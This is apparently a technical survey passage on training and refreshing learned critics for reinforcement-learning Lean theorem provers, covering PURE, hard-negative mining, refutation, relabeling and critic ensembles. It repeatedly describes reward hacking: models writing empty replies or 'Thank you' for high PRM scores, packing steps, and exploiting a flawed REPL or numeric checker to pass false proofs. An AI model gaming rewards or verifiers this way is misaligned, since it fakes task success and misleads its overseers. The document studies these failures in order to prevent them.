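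The opposite rule is to apply the shaping reward only once a theorem has a few successes. Yan and colleagues treat their extra rewards similarly, leaving them unrestricted only when the success rate on a problem exceeds a threshold. The rule assumes that the prover will find its first proofs without help, so it removes the critic from the hardest theorems. Annealing by training step carries a similar but less obvious risk, because the prover may become strong enough for those theorems only after the weight has fallen.

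Solve rates from small samples are also unreliable. If the prover solves a theorem 5% of the time, four attempts will all fail 81% of the time, and 32 attempts will all fail 19% of the time. A rule based on solve rates should therefore pool attempts from several rounds of training.

None of these experiments on gating or annealing a learned process reward involved formal proofs. Yan and colleagues' work in Lean comes closest, but its extra rewards were fixed rules about length and repetition. A prover can satisfy such rules but can't mislead them as it can a critic.

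### PURE: crediting only the worst step

The cap is hard to satisfy when scores add up over a long attempt. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) introduced PURE, the method behind Gadetsky and colleagues' experiments, to avoid summing scores. People who use a PRM to choose between finished solutions often judge each one by its lowest step score, and PURE applies the same standard in training. Each step up to and including the lowest-scoring one gets that lowest score as its return, and later steps get 0. The solution's total therefore stays within the range of a single score, however long the solution is.

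PURE multiplies each step's score r by a weight proportional to e^(−r/0.1) and doesn't change the rest of the training code. For scores of 0.9, 0.8 and −0.5, the last score gets nearly all the weight, so the rewards are almost exactly 0, 0 and −0.5.

Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM on human labels of individual reasoning steps and used it to train three language models on about 8,000 competition problems. When they summed the PRM's scores, training collapsed at step 25, whether or not they added rewards for right answers. The PRM gave high scores to general remarks about how to approach a problem and low scores to faulty calculations, so the model learned to write the remarks and leave out the solution. By step 80, its average over five benchmarks had dropped from 39.5% before training to around 30%.

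With only the worst step credited, training was stable for more than 200 steps and reached a given accuracy in about 30% of the steps that training on right answers needed. At step 270 the model began to exploit the PRM by writing empty replies or phrases such as "Thank you". The PRM scored these highly because it processes text from left to right, so its scores couldn't reflect that no solution would follow. The PRM's reward went up while the share of right answers dropped sharply. The same thing happened in every run that relied on the PRM alone.

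The most successful runs added a reward for right answers on 800 of the 8,000 problems.

| Reward (7-billion-parameter mathematics model) | Average of five benchmarks | AMC23 | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.5 | 47.5 | 37.5 |
| Right answers on all problems | 48.3 | 60.0 | 45.3 |
| PRM only | 48.3 | 60.0 | 45.4 |
| PRM + right answers on 800 problems | 53.3 | 82.5 | 46.0 |

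The paper gives an average of 49.3 for the PRM alone, but the five scores it lists average 48.3. Almost all of the gain behind the 53.3% comes from AMC23, where the model solved nine more of only 40 problems. The scores also come from the best checkpoint of each run. On the two other models, the combination beat the PRM alone by 2 to 3 points, so the benefit is probably real but smaller than the gain reported here.

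The paper describes this mixture as a practical solution to hacking. In later runs by Gadetsky and colleagues, the same share of true rewards didn't reliably prevent hacking, which suggests that the result depends on the PRM and the model.

In one run, Cheng and colleagues doubled the PRM's reward while keeping the reward for correct answers unchanged, and training collapsed at step 365. Long, highly repetitive solutions with correct answers had appeared four steps earlier, and the model learned the pattern almost immediately. They attribute the collapse to these solutions rather than to the weight itself, but had no matched run to separate the two. PURE's main runs used a baseline but did not divide by the standard deviation, so doubling the weight doubled the PRM's influence.

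The choice of baseline caused another exploit. In an early version, the program subtracted the average score per step from every step, so a solution with more steps lost more. The model then wrote everything as one enormous step. Computing the baseline per token fixed this. In Lean, a similar baseline could reward the step packing seen in *REAP* even if packing had no effect on the critic's scores.

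PURE stops a prover from collecting reward by adding steps, but it doesn't correct a critic that is wrong about a state. If the prover moves to the dead end D and then makes harmless moves that leave the score at 0.9, its lowest score is 0.9. If it moves to H and stalls there, its lowest score is 0.6, so D still earns 0.3λ more.

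## Training the critic on hard negatives from failed searches

Reward forms, caps and schedules limit the damage a bad score can do, but the critic still gives the dead end D a 0.9. Retraining can lower that score. The most useful training examples are hard negatives, which are states that the critic scores highly but that did not lead to a proof. Failed searches produce many of them, but a search can also fail from a provable state, so some of the negative labels are wrong.

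### What finished proofs leave out

Wang et al. and Kripner and Straka train their critics only on finished proofs, so the critics learn to predict how long a proof will be, assuming one exists.

Suppose a prover reaches 100 states whose goal is a short strict inequality, and proves 30 of them in two steps each. A critic trained only on the 30 proofs predicts two steps for all 100 states. If the score is 0.9 to the power of the number of steps, each state gets 0.81. A critic trained to predict success on all 100 outcomes gives each state 0.3. More proofs of the same kind wouldn't correct the first critic, because none of them starts from a state the prover failed to prove.

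Some provers learn from failures, such as *HunyuanProver* with its −1 labels. The Harmonic Team's *Aristotle* (2025) describes a Lean prover whose value function learns from proven states and from nearby states that are "disproven or unproven after significant effort". The full system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but the paper doesn't report how much the negatives contributed.

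### The mining procedure

A simple version has five steps:

1. Run the current prover on the training theorems and save the states its failed attempts reach, with the critic's scores.
2. Take the highest-scoring states, with a limit on how many come from one theorem.
3. Search again from each of these states, for a proof and for a refutation.
4. Add the states to the critic's training data, including any that turn out to be provable.
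5. Retrain the critic, continue training the prover, and repeat.

Step 2 concentrates training on the critic's mistakes. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicting a probability, a state with a target of 0 pushes the critic's output down in proportion to the state's current score. If 1% of the failed states score 0.9 and the other 99% score 0.05, a random sample gets only about 15% of its total push from the overrated states, and the rest lowers scores that are already low.

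But selecting training states by both score and outcome can ruin the critic's calibration. Suppose 1,000 states score 0.9 and 900 of them lead to proofs, so the critic is right on average. If the training set includes all 100 failures but only 100 of the successes, the critic will learn to score such states 0.5. The program can correct this by giving each of those successes a weight of 9, or it can select by score alone and keep every outcome.

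The failures themselves differ in how much they reveal:

| Kind of state | What happened | Training target | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuted | The kernel accepted a proof of the negation | 0 | Full |
| Invalid | Every sampled tactic failed or led to an invalid state | Close to 0 | Reduced |
| Unresolved | The search ran out of budget | Estimated chance of success | Low at first, higher after more searches |

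The term "invalid" comes from *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving*. Whether a state gets this label depends on which tactics the prover happened to try. A provable state can be labeled invalid if it has only one workable tactic and the prover proposes that tactic so seldom that every sample misses it. The label also misses many real dead ends. For example, the tactic `exfalso`, which replaces any goal with `False`, is always legal, so trying it can keep a hopeless state in the unresolved group.

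A program that records failures also needs to record their causes. *LeanPolish* (Bourigault, 2026), a study of data from a tool that shortens Lean proofs, logs timeouts separately from Lean errors because a tactic that timed out might have worked with more time. A tactic that the search never tried has an unknown outcome and shouldn't count as a failure.

One round of mining is rarely enough. After the critic learns to give n < n^2 a low score, the prover might use transitivity to replace n ≤ n^2 with the two goals n ≤ 2n and 2n ≤ n^2. The second goal is false only at n = 1, and a critic that has only learned to give strict inequalities low scores could score it highly. New negatives have to come from the current prover because an older one may never have reached these states.

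### False negatives

The main objection to this method is that it may teach the critic to avoid provable states. If each search from a state succeeds with probability p, and the searches are independent, the chance that k searches all fail is

(1 − p)^k

If each search has a 5% chance of proving a provable state, 8 independent searches will all fail 66% of the time, and 64 will all fail 4% of the time. If the chance is 1%, 64 independent searches will all fail 53% of the time. But searches are rarely independent. If the proof needs a lemma that the prover lacks, every search may fail, and repeating the search with the same prover gives no further evidence about whether the state is provable.

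Mining makes this worse because it picks the states that the critic scores highly, and with a good critic those states are often provable. The table shows the share of failed states that are provable if every provable state has p = 0.05 and the rest are dead ends.

| Failed searches per state | If 20% were provable at first | If 80% were provable at first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80% |
| 8 | 14% | 73% |
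| 64 | 1% | 13% |

If the critic is poor, its top-scored states may resemble the middle column, and eight failures are fairly good evidence that a state is dead. A good critic's top-scored states resemble the last column, so labelling them all dead after eight failures would be wrong nearly three times out of four.

The harm from giving a state a target of 0 after a failed search depends on what the critic is supposed to predict. If it predicts the current prover's chance of success, a state with p = 0.05 should score 0.05, so a target of 0 is only slightly too low. This error hardly matters on an easy theorem, but on a hard one the gap between 0.05 and 0 may be the only difference between a good move and a dead end. GRPO can also magnify small score differences when every attempt in a group fails.

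A better target for an unresolved state is an estimate of p. If all values of p from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely before the first search, the estimate after k searches have all failed is 1/(k + 2), which is 0.10 after 8 failures and 0.015 after 64. A lower starting estimate makes more sense for hard theorems, and an auditor can get one from the success rate of similar states. Stronger provers will later finish some of these proofs, so the labels need to be updated.

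### The HyperTree Proof Search ablation

A 2022 experiment shows how much the treatment of unresolved goals can matter. *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* trained a critic to guide tree search, using targets of 1 for solved goals and 0 for invalid ones. For unresolved goals, it compared a "soft" target with a "hard" target of 0.

The soft target comes from the search's statistics. In each round, the search chooses a tactic at every goal until it reaches goals it hasn't explored. Of these, a solved goal counts as 1, an invalid one as 0, and any other gets the critic's score. The search multiplies these values together as it moves back up the tree. N is the number of rounds that used tactic t at goal g, and W is the sum of the values from those rounds. The target for g is W/N for the tactic that the search ranks highest. If four rounds used that tactic and returned 0.9, 0.6,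 0.5 and 0.8, W is 2.8 and the soft target is 0.7.

| Theorems solved | Soft targets | No critic | Hard targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equations (mathematical identities) | 78.1% | 65.6% | 63.1% |
| Metamath, validation set | 68.6% | 64.8% | 67.6% |
| Metamath, test set | 57.4% | 52.2% | 57.4% |

Equations is a simple environment the researchers built for proving identities and inequalities, and Metamath is an older proof language. The Equations test contained 160 identities, so the percentages correspond to 125 solved with soft targets, 105 with no critic and 101 with hard targets. Hard targets clearly did worse than soft ones, but the difference of four identities between hard targets and no critic could be chance. The paper calls the hard targets "too pessimistic". On Metamath, hard targets did as well as soft ones on the test set and almost as well on the validation set, and they beat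 having no critic on both.

The strength of the starting prover may explain the difference. On Equations, a prover without this training never proved more than 36% of the identities, so most early searches failed and the hard rule labelled many useful goals as 0. The equivalent prover on Metamath already solved 61% of the validation theorems within eight attempts, which left fewer goals to mislabel.

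The experiment tested critics as guides for search, and soft targets would lose part of their advantage if the critic were used for a shaping reward instead. The soft target includes the critic's own scores, so it can preserve the critic's errors. If a search from D tries only moves that keep the strict inequality, the returned values and the target for D stay near 0.9. The target falls to 0 only when the search splits into cases, reaches 0 < 0^2 and classifies it as invalid. Estimating success from actual outcomes is safer for states that the prover might be exploiting.

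### Refutation gives certain labels

Lean can confirm that D is a dead end by checking a proof, with n = 0 as the counterexample, that n < n^2 doesn't hold for every natural number. Once the kernel accepts this proof, no later prover can overturn the dead-end label, assuming that Lean's logic is consistent.

The label also applies to every state the prover can reach from D, because completing any of them would prove D. It doesn't apply to S, because the prover can still move from S to H. If a tactic splits D into separate goals, at least one of them must be unprovable, but the refutation of D doesn't show which one.

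Refutable goals seem to be common. *Goedel-Architect* (2026) describes a prover that plans each proof as a set of smaller lemmas and revises the plan when a lemma turns out to be false. Over 16 rounds of revision, the prover disproved one to four of its own lemmas on 292 of 672 competition problems. A prover trained to get high scores from a critic may produce a different mix of lemmas.

Finding a counterexample and proving that it works can be separate steps. In *Learning to Disprove* (2026), a language model proposes a counterexample in ordinary language, and a Lean prover turns it into a formal proof. For simple arithmetic goals, a program can try small numbers first.

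#### What to negate

The negation has to cover the whole goal, including its variables and hypotheses. At D, the correct negation is "it is not true that n < n^2 for all n", which n = 0 proves. If a program keeps n fixed and negates only the conclusion, it produces the goal n ≥ n^2, which is also false, for example at n = 2, so the search would never refute D.

Leaving out hypotheses is worse because it can produce false refutations. The goal n < n^2 is provable in a state with the hypothesis 2 ≤ n, but without that hypothesis the program would find the counterexample n = 0 and label the state as dead. Contradictory hypotheses cause a similar error. No natural number satisfies n < 0, so from that hypothesis Lean can prove any goal and also its negation. Negating only the conclusion would then mark a provable state as refuted.

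The prover's instructions in *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) avoid these errors for whole theorems. The model must negate the complete original statement, with every parameter and hypothesis inside the negation, and may not switch to a disproof merely because the proof seems hard. The same way of negating works for a proof state if the program first turns the state's variables and hypotheses back into one closed statement.

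To refute a state with placeholders, the program has to show that no choice of values satisfies all the goals together, as it could for 5 ≤ ?m and ?m ≤ 2. Finding one value that fails is not enough. With the goals 2 ≤ ?m and ?m ≤ 5, choosing 7 for ?m makes the second goal false, but 3 satisfies both. *Aristotle* attempts refutations only on states with a single goal. A mining program could also leave states with placeholders in the unresolved group.

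#### How much effort to spend on disproofs

According to the supplement by Hubert and colleagues, the disproof rate in AlphaProof's main training was 50%, so an attempt at a statement was as likely to try to disprove it as to prove it. A disproved statement then got a sampling weight of 0, compared with 0.1 for an undecided statement and 1 for one at the edge of the prover's ability. The search budget started at 250 simulations and grew by 17% with each failure, reaching its limit of 16,000 after 27 failures.

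The even split suited a training set of about 80 million machine-translated statements, many of which could be false, and it gave AlphaProof practice at refutation. For 2024 Olympiad problems that asked for an answer, a language model generated hundreds of candidates, and Hubert and colleagues report that AlphaProof quickly refuted most of the wrong ones.

To produce hard negatives, the program would have to refute individual proof states. *Aristotle* comes closer to this by adding the negation of each single-goal state as an extra move, so the search algorithm controls how much effort goes into disproving the state. A disproof is a successful proof of the negated statement, so on its own it gives the critic another positive example. The program must separately record the original state with a target of 0.

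A critic trained only on refuted states would get a biased sample, because counterexamples are easy to find for claims about small numbers but much harder to find for claims about infinite sets or continuous functions. The prover could move to dead ends in those harder areas, where the critic has had few negative training examples. The unresolved states are therefore worth keeping in the training data, even though their labels are uncertain.

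### Negatives from the same theorem

If a critic's positive examples come from easy theorems and its negatives from hard ones, it can learn to separate them by recognizing the theorem. That doesn't help a prover choose between D and H, which belong to the same proof.

Some of the training pairs in *InternLM2.5-StepProver* rank a state on a successful path above a sibling, a state from the same parent that hadn't led to a proof. Wu and colleagues justify this ranking by arguing that a proof could always go from the sibling back to the successful state, which puts the sibling at least one step further from a finished proof.

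The argument assumes that the prover can get back, but it can't get from D to H, because Lean never accepts a tactic that reduces a false goal to true ones. The label is still correct here, since D deserves the lower score. The label is wrong when the sibling has a shorter proof that the search didn't find. A sibling that the search never expanded is unknown in Bourigault's sense, and treating it as worse trains the critic to agree with the old search. Sibling pairs also require a successful path, so they can't come from theorems the prover has never solved.

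Good results on same-theorem comparisons don't guarantee a useful critic either. *Predicting the Next State Is Not Enough* (Choudhary, 2026) trained two small models on individual proof steps from Lean's library. One, a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), learned mainly to predict a numerical representation of the state that a tactic would produce. The other, trained with a loss called InfoNCE, learned to distinguish the correct next state from those of 31 other training examples.

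| Test | JEPA | InfoNCE | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct state chosen, 16 alternatives from the same theorem | 50.2% | 31.6% | 7.1% |
| Correct state chosen, 64 alternatives from other theorems | 78.4% | 81.1% | – |
| Theorems solved when the model orders the search (of 987) | 282.3 | 289.7 | 303.7 |

Whether InfoNCE or JEPA looked better depended on where the negatives came from. InfoNCE did better on negatives from other theorems, which makes sense because random training examples come mostly from different theorems. But neither model helped the search. Ordering states by the tactic generator's own confidence solved 308 theorems, about 26 more than JEPA, and even the untrained model did better than both trained ones.

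Choudhary's models never learned which states lead to proofs. Their negatives were other states from the library's proofs, not states from failed searches, so the experiment doesn't show that hard negatives are useless. The experiment is a good reason to judge a new critic by whether the search finds proofs instead of by how well the critic separates positives from negatives. Choudhary tested only one tactic generator and one small encoder.

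### Learning the old prover's style

A critic can also separate proved from failed states by features unrelated to provability. Bourigault found an extreme case. A proof-shortening tool tried a fixed list of tactics in order, stopped at the first one that worked, and logged the earlier ones as failures. A model trained on this data chose the working tactic in all 718 test groups. A rule that ignored the goal and picked whichever tactic in the group came latest in the list did equally well, because the working tactic was always the last one tried.

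Bourigault then made the tool try the whole list at each state, which took only 1.1 to 1.3 times as long. The task became choosing the shortest acceptable tactic for each of 2,388 new states. The simple rule was never right, while a retrained model was right 70.1% of the time. Without access to the goal, the model was still right 51.0% of the time, which means that much of its accuracy came from other clues.

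Hard negatives from an old prover's failed searches can create a new exploit if a superficial feature distinguishes failed states from proved ones. Suppose the old prover's failed attempts accumulate unused facts, so that failed states average 15 hypotheses and proved ones average 5. A critic can get most labels right by counting hypotheses. A prover trained on that critic's score can then use `clear` to delete hypotheses, including ones it needs, and earn more reward without getting closer to a proof.

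Randomly renaming hypotheses and shuffling their order removes some of these clues. Kripner and Straka do this when they draw training examples from finished proofs. Doing the same to failed states would prevent a critic from using names or order to identify the prover, although the number of hypotheses would remain visible. It also helps to take the proved and failed states from the same version of the prover and, where possible, from the same theorems.

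An auditor can test for this problem by training a second model only on surface features, such as the length of the state and the number of hypotheses. If this model predicts the labels almost as well as the critic does, the critic may be using the same features. Bourigault's comparison with and without the goal is a test of this kind.

Nearly identical states are harder for the critic to tell apart by style. *Learning to Disprove* creates false statements by removing a hypothesis from a theorem. In one example, removing the condition that a number isn't 420 allows 420 as a counterexample. Similarly, removing 2 ≤ n from the provable state with the goal n < n^2 gives the false state D. The training data should also contain pairs where the removed hypothesis was unnecessary and both states are provable, or the critic may learn that shorter states are worse.

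## Relabeling states with kernel-verified outcomes

A failed search shows only that one prover didn't find a proof within one search limit, so its label for a state can become outdated. Relabeling means running new attempts from such states, checking the results with the kernel and retraining the critic on them. This corrects the critic's errors more directly than a cap or a different reward form, because it measures the success rate that the critic should predict. However, it takes a lot of compute, and it helps only if the new labels arrive before the prover has learned to rely on an exploit.

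### Labels that last and labels that expire

Once the kernel has accepted a proof or refutation of a state, that label stays correct however the prover changes, as long as the statement, Lean and its library stay the same. These can change over a long project. In the dataset Kripner and Straka took their training theorems from, 5,529 statements, about 5%, were incompatible with their version of Lean.

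A "not proved" label can quickly become outdated. When Wang and colleagues began reinforcement learning, their prover solved 19.16% of about 25,000 training problems with one search each. After four stages it solved 45.27%, so it must have solved at least 32% of the problems it had initially failed. The search budget also grew over these stages, which may explain part of the rise, but the old labels for those problems are outdated whatever the cause.

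Step counts also become outdated when the prover finds a shorter proof. The prover in *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* first proved cos(2x) = 1 − 2 sin(x)^2 in 130 steps and later found a 27-step proof. The old count is still a valid upper bound on the length of the shortest proof, but a critic trained on it would greatly overestimate how far the theorem is from a finished proof.

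### Provability and success under a given prover

Even a proved state needs fresh attempts if the critic predicts a prover's chance of success. Suppose the prover finishes the proof from a state once in 64 attempts. Using the same kind of estimate as for failed searches, (successes + 1)/(attempts + 2), its success rate there is about 0.03. A critic that scored the state 1 would be right that it is provable, but the value–success gap would be 0.97.

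| Result of the attempts | Target if the critic predicts provability | Target if it predicts success |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel-accepted proof | 1, permanently | Recent success rate |
| Kernel-accepted refutation | 0, permanently | 0, permanently |
| Neither | Unknown | Recent success rate |

Provability alone makes a weak shaping reward. S and H are both provable, so both would score 1, and a reward based on changes in score would be zero for moving from one to the other. The critic could only penalize moves into dead ends. A critic that predicts the prover's success can also reward progress, but its labels have to be kept current.

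Fresh attempts add little information on theorems the prover never solves. After four failures each, D and H would both get a target of 1/6, and only a refutation of D would distinguish them.

The labels also depend on which prover makes these attempts. A prover that has learned to collect the shaping reward and then give up will also fail from H, although H is as provable as before. A critic trained on those failures would lower its score for H, further reducing the prover's incentive to make the better move. Using a copy of the prover trained only on the outcome reward avoids this problem, but that copy needs its own regular updates.

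### What counts as verified

Relabeling can make labels less accurate if the checker is faulty. Early versions of Equations, the simple environment used in *HyperTree Proof Search*, verified numerical facts approximately. The environment rounded both e^(−e^(e^2)) and e^(−e^(e^3)) to 0, and the prover used their apparent equality to prove that 2 = 3. The prover could prove any statement with tricks like this until the researchers restricted the numerical check to exact rational arithmetic. A relabeling program with such a checker would give false states high targets, and extra proof attempts would make the wrong labels look more certain.

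Kripner and Straka found a similar flaw in software for Lean. Their prover sends its tactics through the Lean REPL, a program that runs them one at a time and returns the resulting goals. The REPL's original version didn't use the kernel to check the pieces of proof that the tactics built. The prover exploited this and produced 12 incorrect proofs on the validation half of miniF2F. One of them was for a true theorem, so a search for counterexamples would not have exposed it. Lean itself rejected that proof because it contained a placeholder that Lean couldn't fill in.

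An April 2025 update to the REPL fixed the flaw by checking the whole unfinished proof after every tactic, but it introduced the opposite error. When a prover states an intermediate fact, the REPL lets it prove that fact and continue the main argument separately. Neither branch includes the other's steps, so each always contains a hole and the kernel rejects it. A critic trained on the resulting labels could learn that stating intermediate facts does not help complete a proof.

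Kripner and Straka's own correction checks only the new piece that each tactic adds. If every piece is correct, so is the whole proof. Total checking time then grows linearly with proof length instead of quadratically. *HyperTree Proof Search* had already checked Lean proofs piece by piece in 2022. Like Wang and colleagues, Kripner and Straka still recheck every finished proof in full. *REAP* also blocks tactics that contain `sorry` before running them.

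A relabeling program can apply the same standard to a state in the middle of a proof. If the state contains all the open goals, the program combines the tactics that reached the state with those that finished the proof, then checks the whole proof from the original theorem. If the critic scores goals separately, the program can export the goal and its hypotheses as a separate theorem. A failed replay counts as a failed attempt but not as a refutation, and it is worth investigating because it may reveal a software fault.

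### A relabeling procedure

No published experiment has established the best settings for a proof-progress critic, but a reasonable procedure has five steps:

1. Choose states from the current prover's recent attempts, some at random and some from the highest-scoring ones. Add disputed states, where the critic's score differs most from the stored success rate.
2. Run four attempts from each state, and more where the result disagrees strongly with the score.
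3. Use one fixed search budget for all success rates, and store results from larger budgets separately.
4. Check every proof in full, and save the counts with the versions of the prover, Lean and the library.
5. Retrain the critic on a mixture of new and old labels, and test it before using it as a reward.

Four attempts can be enough to expose a serious error in the critic's score. If a state's true success rate were 0.9, four independent attempts would all fail only once in 10,000 cases, so four failures from D are strong evidence against its score. If a state were correctly scored at 0.3, all four attempts would still fail 24% of the time, so such states need more attempts before anyone can say that the critic is wrong.

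A larger search budget can find proofs that the normal one misses, which helps settle whether a state is provable. But if some success rates come from searches of 512 steps and others from searches of 8,192, the critic learns a mixture that matches neither budget. The same problem arises when the program pools old and new attempts. If an old prover succeeded in two of eight attempts and the current one succeeds in six of eight, pooling gives 0.5, though the current rate is closer to 0.75. New results should replace old ones for the same state once there are enough of them. Until then, the old results can count for less.

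Proofs and refutations should go into a separate, permanent store. *HyperTree Proof Search* kept its critic's training examples in a queue of limited size and discarded the oldest when the queue was full. This is a simple way to remove expired labels, but it also discards refutations that are still correct. A large queue may never discard anything. Kripner and Straka list a limit of 250,000 proof steps, with 100 new ones per training step, so a run of 100 training steps would not fill the queue.

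### What relabeling costs

Suppose each training step uses 256 theorems with eight attempts each, or 2,048 attempts. A relabeling round makes four attempts from each of 1,000 states, then 12 more from each of the 200 most disputed states, for a total of 6,400. For the table, we assume that every attempt uses the same amount of compute and that a training attempt passes through ten states.

| Schedule | Relabeling attempts | Extra attempts compared with training |
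|---|---|---|
| Every visited state, four attempts each | 81,920 per step | 4,000% |
| 1,000 states every 5 steps | 6,400 per round | 63% |
| 1,000 states every 20 steps | 6,400 per round | 16% |
| 250 states every 5 steps | 1,600 per round | 16% |

Most projects cannot label every state. Small, frequent rounds of relabeling take the same total compute as large, infrequent ones and reveal exploitation sooner, although each round's results are less precise.

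Failed attempts use more compute than successful ones, because a successful search stops early and a failed one uses its whole budget. If successes take 100 search steps on average, failures take 512 and 30% of attempts succeed, the failures use 92% of the compute. Relabeling therefore takes the most compute when the prover is exploiting the critic and many high-scoring states are dead ends. Trying a quick refutation first saves some of this compute, and a refuted state never needs to be attempted again.

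Training also produces some labels without extra attempts. Each training attempt that passes through state H counts as a success for H if it ends in a proof and a failure otherwise. Each label is a noisy but unbiased estimate of the current prover's success rate from H. Extra attempts are most useful for states that are rare, highly scored or disputed, and for checking whether the prover is giving up on good states.

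### Evidence that refreshing helps

*HyperTree Proof Search* (2022) made the oldest comparison. Its provers normally loaded the newest model every five minutes, but on Equations it also tested reloading every hour, every six hours and never. The more often the provers reloaded, the more identities they had solved at any given time. On Metamath, a fixed model levelled off at 66% of the validation theorems, while the regularly updated one passed 74% after seven days. Each reload updated both the prover and the critic, so the experiment doesn't show how much the fresh critic contributed. The critic only guided the search, and the prover did not train on its scores.

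Li, Tian and Wang (2026), in *Compile to Compress*, retrained a critic in rounds. Their Lean prover writes whole proofs, and the search either repairs a failed proof or starts again. They trained the critic on pairs of attempts to rank later attempts on a successful path above earlier ones, and a fresh start above any failed proof that was not on a successful path. The first critic learned from random searches. Each later critic also learned from searches guided by its predecessor, so it saw the kinds of attempt its predecessor favoured.

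With Li, Tian and Wang's 32-billion-parameter prover and 256 attempts per problem, the critic solved 110 of 660 Putnam problems, compared with 104 for random choice. With 64 attempts, both solved 63. The gain was clearer on another set of 360 olympiad problems, where the critic solved 124 and random choice solved 109. These results are modest evidence for using a critic, but little evidence about the value of retraining it, because they didn't compare the first critic with later ones. Their label for failed proofs can also become outdated, since a better prover might repair a proof that an earlier one didn't.

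#### Reward models that learn during training

The closest evidence on a refreshed reward comes from informal mathematics and programming. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, introduced PRIME, which updates a PRM on every batch of solutions. The PRM is a language model that starts as a copy of the policy. Its reward for a token is

r = β log(π_φ / π_ref)

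where π_φ is the probability that the PRM gives the token, π_ref is the probability under a frozen reference model, and β is a constant. During training, the sum of these rewards over a solution has to predict whether the solution is correct. The PRM therefore needs only the outcome labels that the policy's training already uses. By contrast, Cui and colleagues estimate that labelling each step by running new continuations takes about ten times as many attempts.

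After 240 steps, PRIME averaged 41.0% on seven benchmarks, compared with 36.9% for training on outcomes alone. Cui and colleagues also compared three PRMs. The first started from the policy's initial model and was updated during training. The second had extra training beforehand and was also updated, while the third was the same pretrained model kept frozen. The first did best, and Cui and colleagues conclude that updating the PRM is key to the method. But the first and third PRMs also had different starting points, so the gap between them doesn't measure the benefit of updating alone.

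PRIME would be easy to try in Lean, with the kernel supplying the outcome labels. But it trains only on problems of medium difficulty for the current policy, so its results don't apply to theorems that the prover never solves. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) identifies another weakness: the PRM learns from complete solutions but has to score unfinished ones. The PRM can learn from a failed attempt through D that something went wrong, but not which tactic caused the failure. New attempts from D itself would locate the mistake more precisely.

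In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) also trained a policy and a reward model together, and faced an asymmetry much like the one in Lean. Their rule-based answer checker was right 96% of the time when it accepted an answer, but it accepted only 63% of correct answers. They therefore used accepted solutions as positive examples but didn't treat rejected ones as negative. To get negatives, they had another language model rewrite correct solutions to end in wrong answers.

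Hong and colleagues report that this reduced reward hacking, but average accuracy rose by only 0.54% on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The artificial negatives are a drawback for a proof-progress critic because they resemble correct solutions with an error added, and a prover may find exploits that look quite different. States from the current prover's own attempts are more likely to include such exploits.

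### Updates that come too late

How often a critic needs new labels depends on how fast the prover finds the critic's errors, which varies widely. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), the rewards from a fixed learned checker for mathematical answers tracked GPT-4o's judgements for about 450 training iterations, then diverged sharply, and training eventually collapsed. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy trained with a weak language model as the judge peaked at step 200. With a stronger judge, the policy was still improving at the end of training, though some exploitation remained.

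Other exploits appear much sooner. Cheng and colleagues' training collapsed at step 25 when they summed the PRM's scores, and the ungated reasoning score in *ReCode* was near its maximum after 50 steps. Refreshing every 100 steps would have been early enough for the answer-checker exploit but too late for these two. The runs used different models and batch sizes, so the step counts are only a rough guide.

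Suppose the prover moves to D in 1% of its attempts, and this share doubles every five steps. The share would be 2% at a refresh after five steps, 16% at one after 20 steps, and nearly 100% after 33 steps. A fixed schedule should therefore have a trigger for an early refresh, such as a growing value–success gap among the top-scored states.

A late correction may also have little effect. Under GRPO, if every attempt in a group moves to D and stops there, a corrected critic gives them all the same low score, so every advantage is zero. The prover can learn to avoid D only from groups in which some attempts go elsewhere. If 98% of attempts move to D, only 15% of groups of eight include an attempt that doesn't. Restoring a prover checkpoint from before the exploit is then probably faster than waiting for the current prover to recover.

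### A moving reward and forgotten exploits

Retraining the critic too often or too strongly can change the reward for the same tactic from one batch to the next, which makes the prover's value estimates outdated. As with potential-based shaping, the same version of the critic should score every attempt in a group from start to finish. If a retrained critic differs greatly from the previous version, lowering the shaping weight for the first few steps gives the value estimates time to adjust.

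Training can remain stable while the reward changes. PRIME's PRM changed with every batch and had twice the policy's learning rate, yet the policy's average score rose from 41.7% to 43.9% between steps 320 and 592. That PRM started from the same model as the policy and learned from the policy's latest solutions. A critic that changes abruptly after a long interval could be more destabilizing.

The critic can also start scoring an exploit highly again after learning to reject it. Once D gets a low score, the prover stops visiting it, so recent attempts contain no new examples of D. If the old examples drop out of the training data, the critic's score for D may rise, and the prover can return to it. For example, a queue that holds 100,000 labels and receives 5,000 new ones per round keeps each label for 20 rounds.

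Refuted states are well suited to preventing this because their labels always stay correct. The program can include some in every retraining batch and hold out others as a test. If a new critic scores the test states higher than the old one did, the designer can reject it before the prover trains on its scores. Some of the test states should come from theorems the critic has never trained on, because a critic could memorize D and still overrate the next false inequality.

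## Ensembles of critics and penalties for uncertainty

Relabeling corrects a critic only after someone has run new proof attempts from the states it overrates. An ensemble of critics can flag a doubtful state earlier. If the critics' scores for a state differ widely, at least some of them must be wrong, so the program can lower the reward there until a proof attempt resolves the disagreement. This fails when all the critics make the same mistake, and critics for Lean are likely to share many mistakes.

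### Three ways to combine the scores

For a state s with scores V_1(s), …, V_k(s) from k critics, the usual rules are:

Mean: the average of the k scores

Minimum: the lowest of the k scores

Penalized mean: the average − c × the variance of the k scores

The coefficient c sets the size of the uncertainty penalty. The table applies the rules with c = 1 to invented scores for the dead end D and the provable state H.

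| State | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Penalized mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, one critic fooled | 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| D, four critics fooled | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| D, all critics fooled | 0.92, 0.91, 0.90, 0.89, 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| H | 0.7, 0.65, 0.6, 0.55, 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

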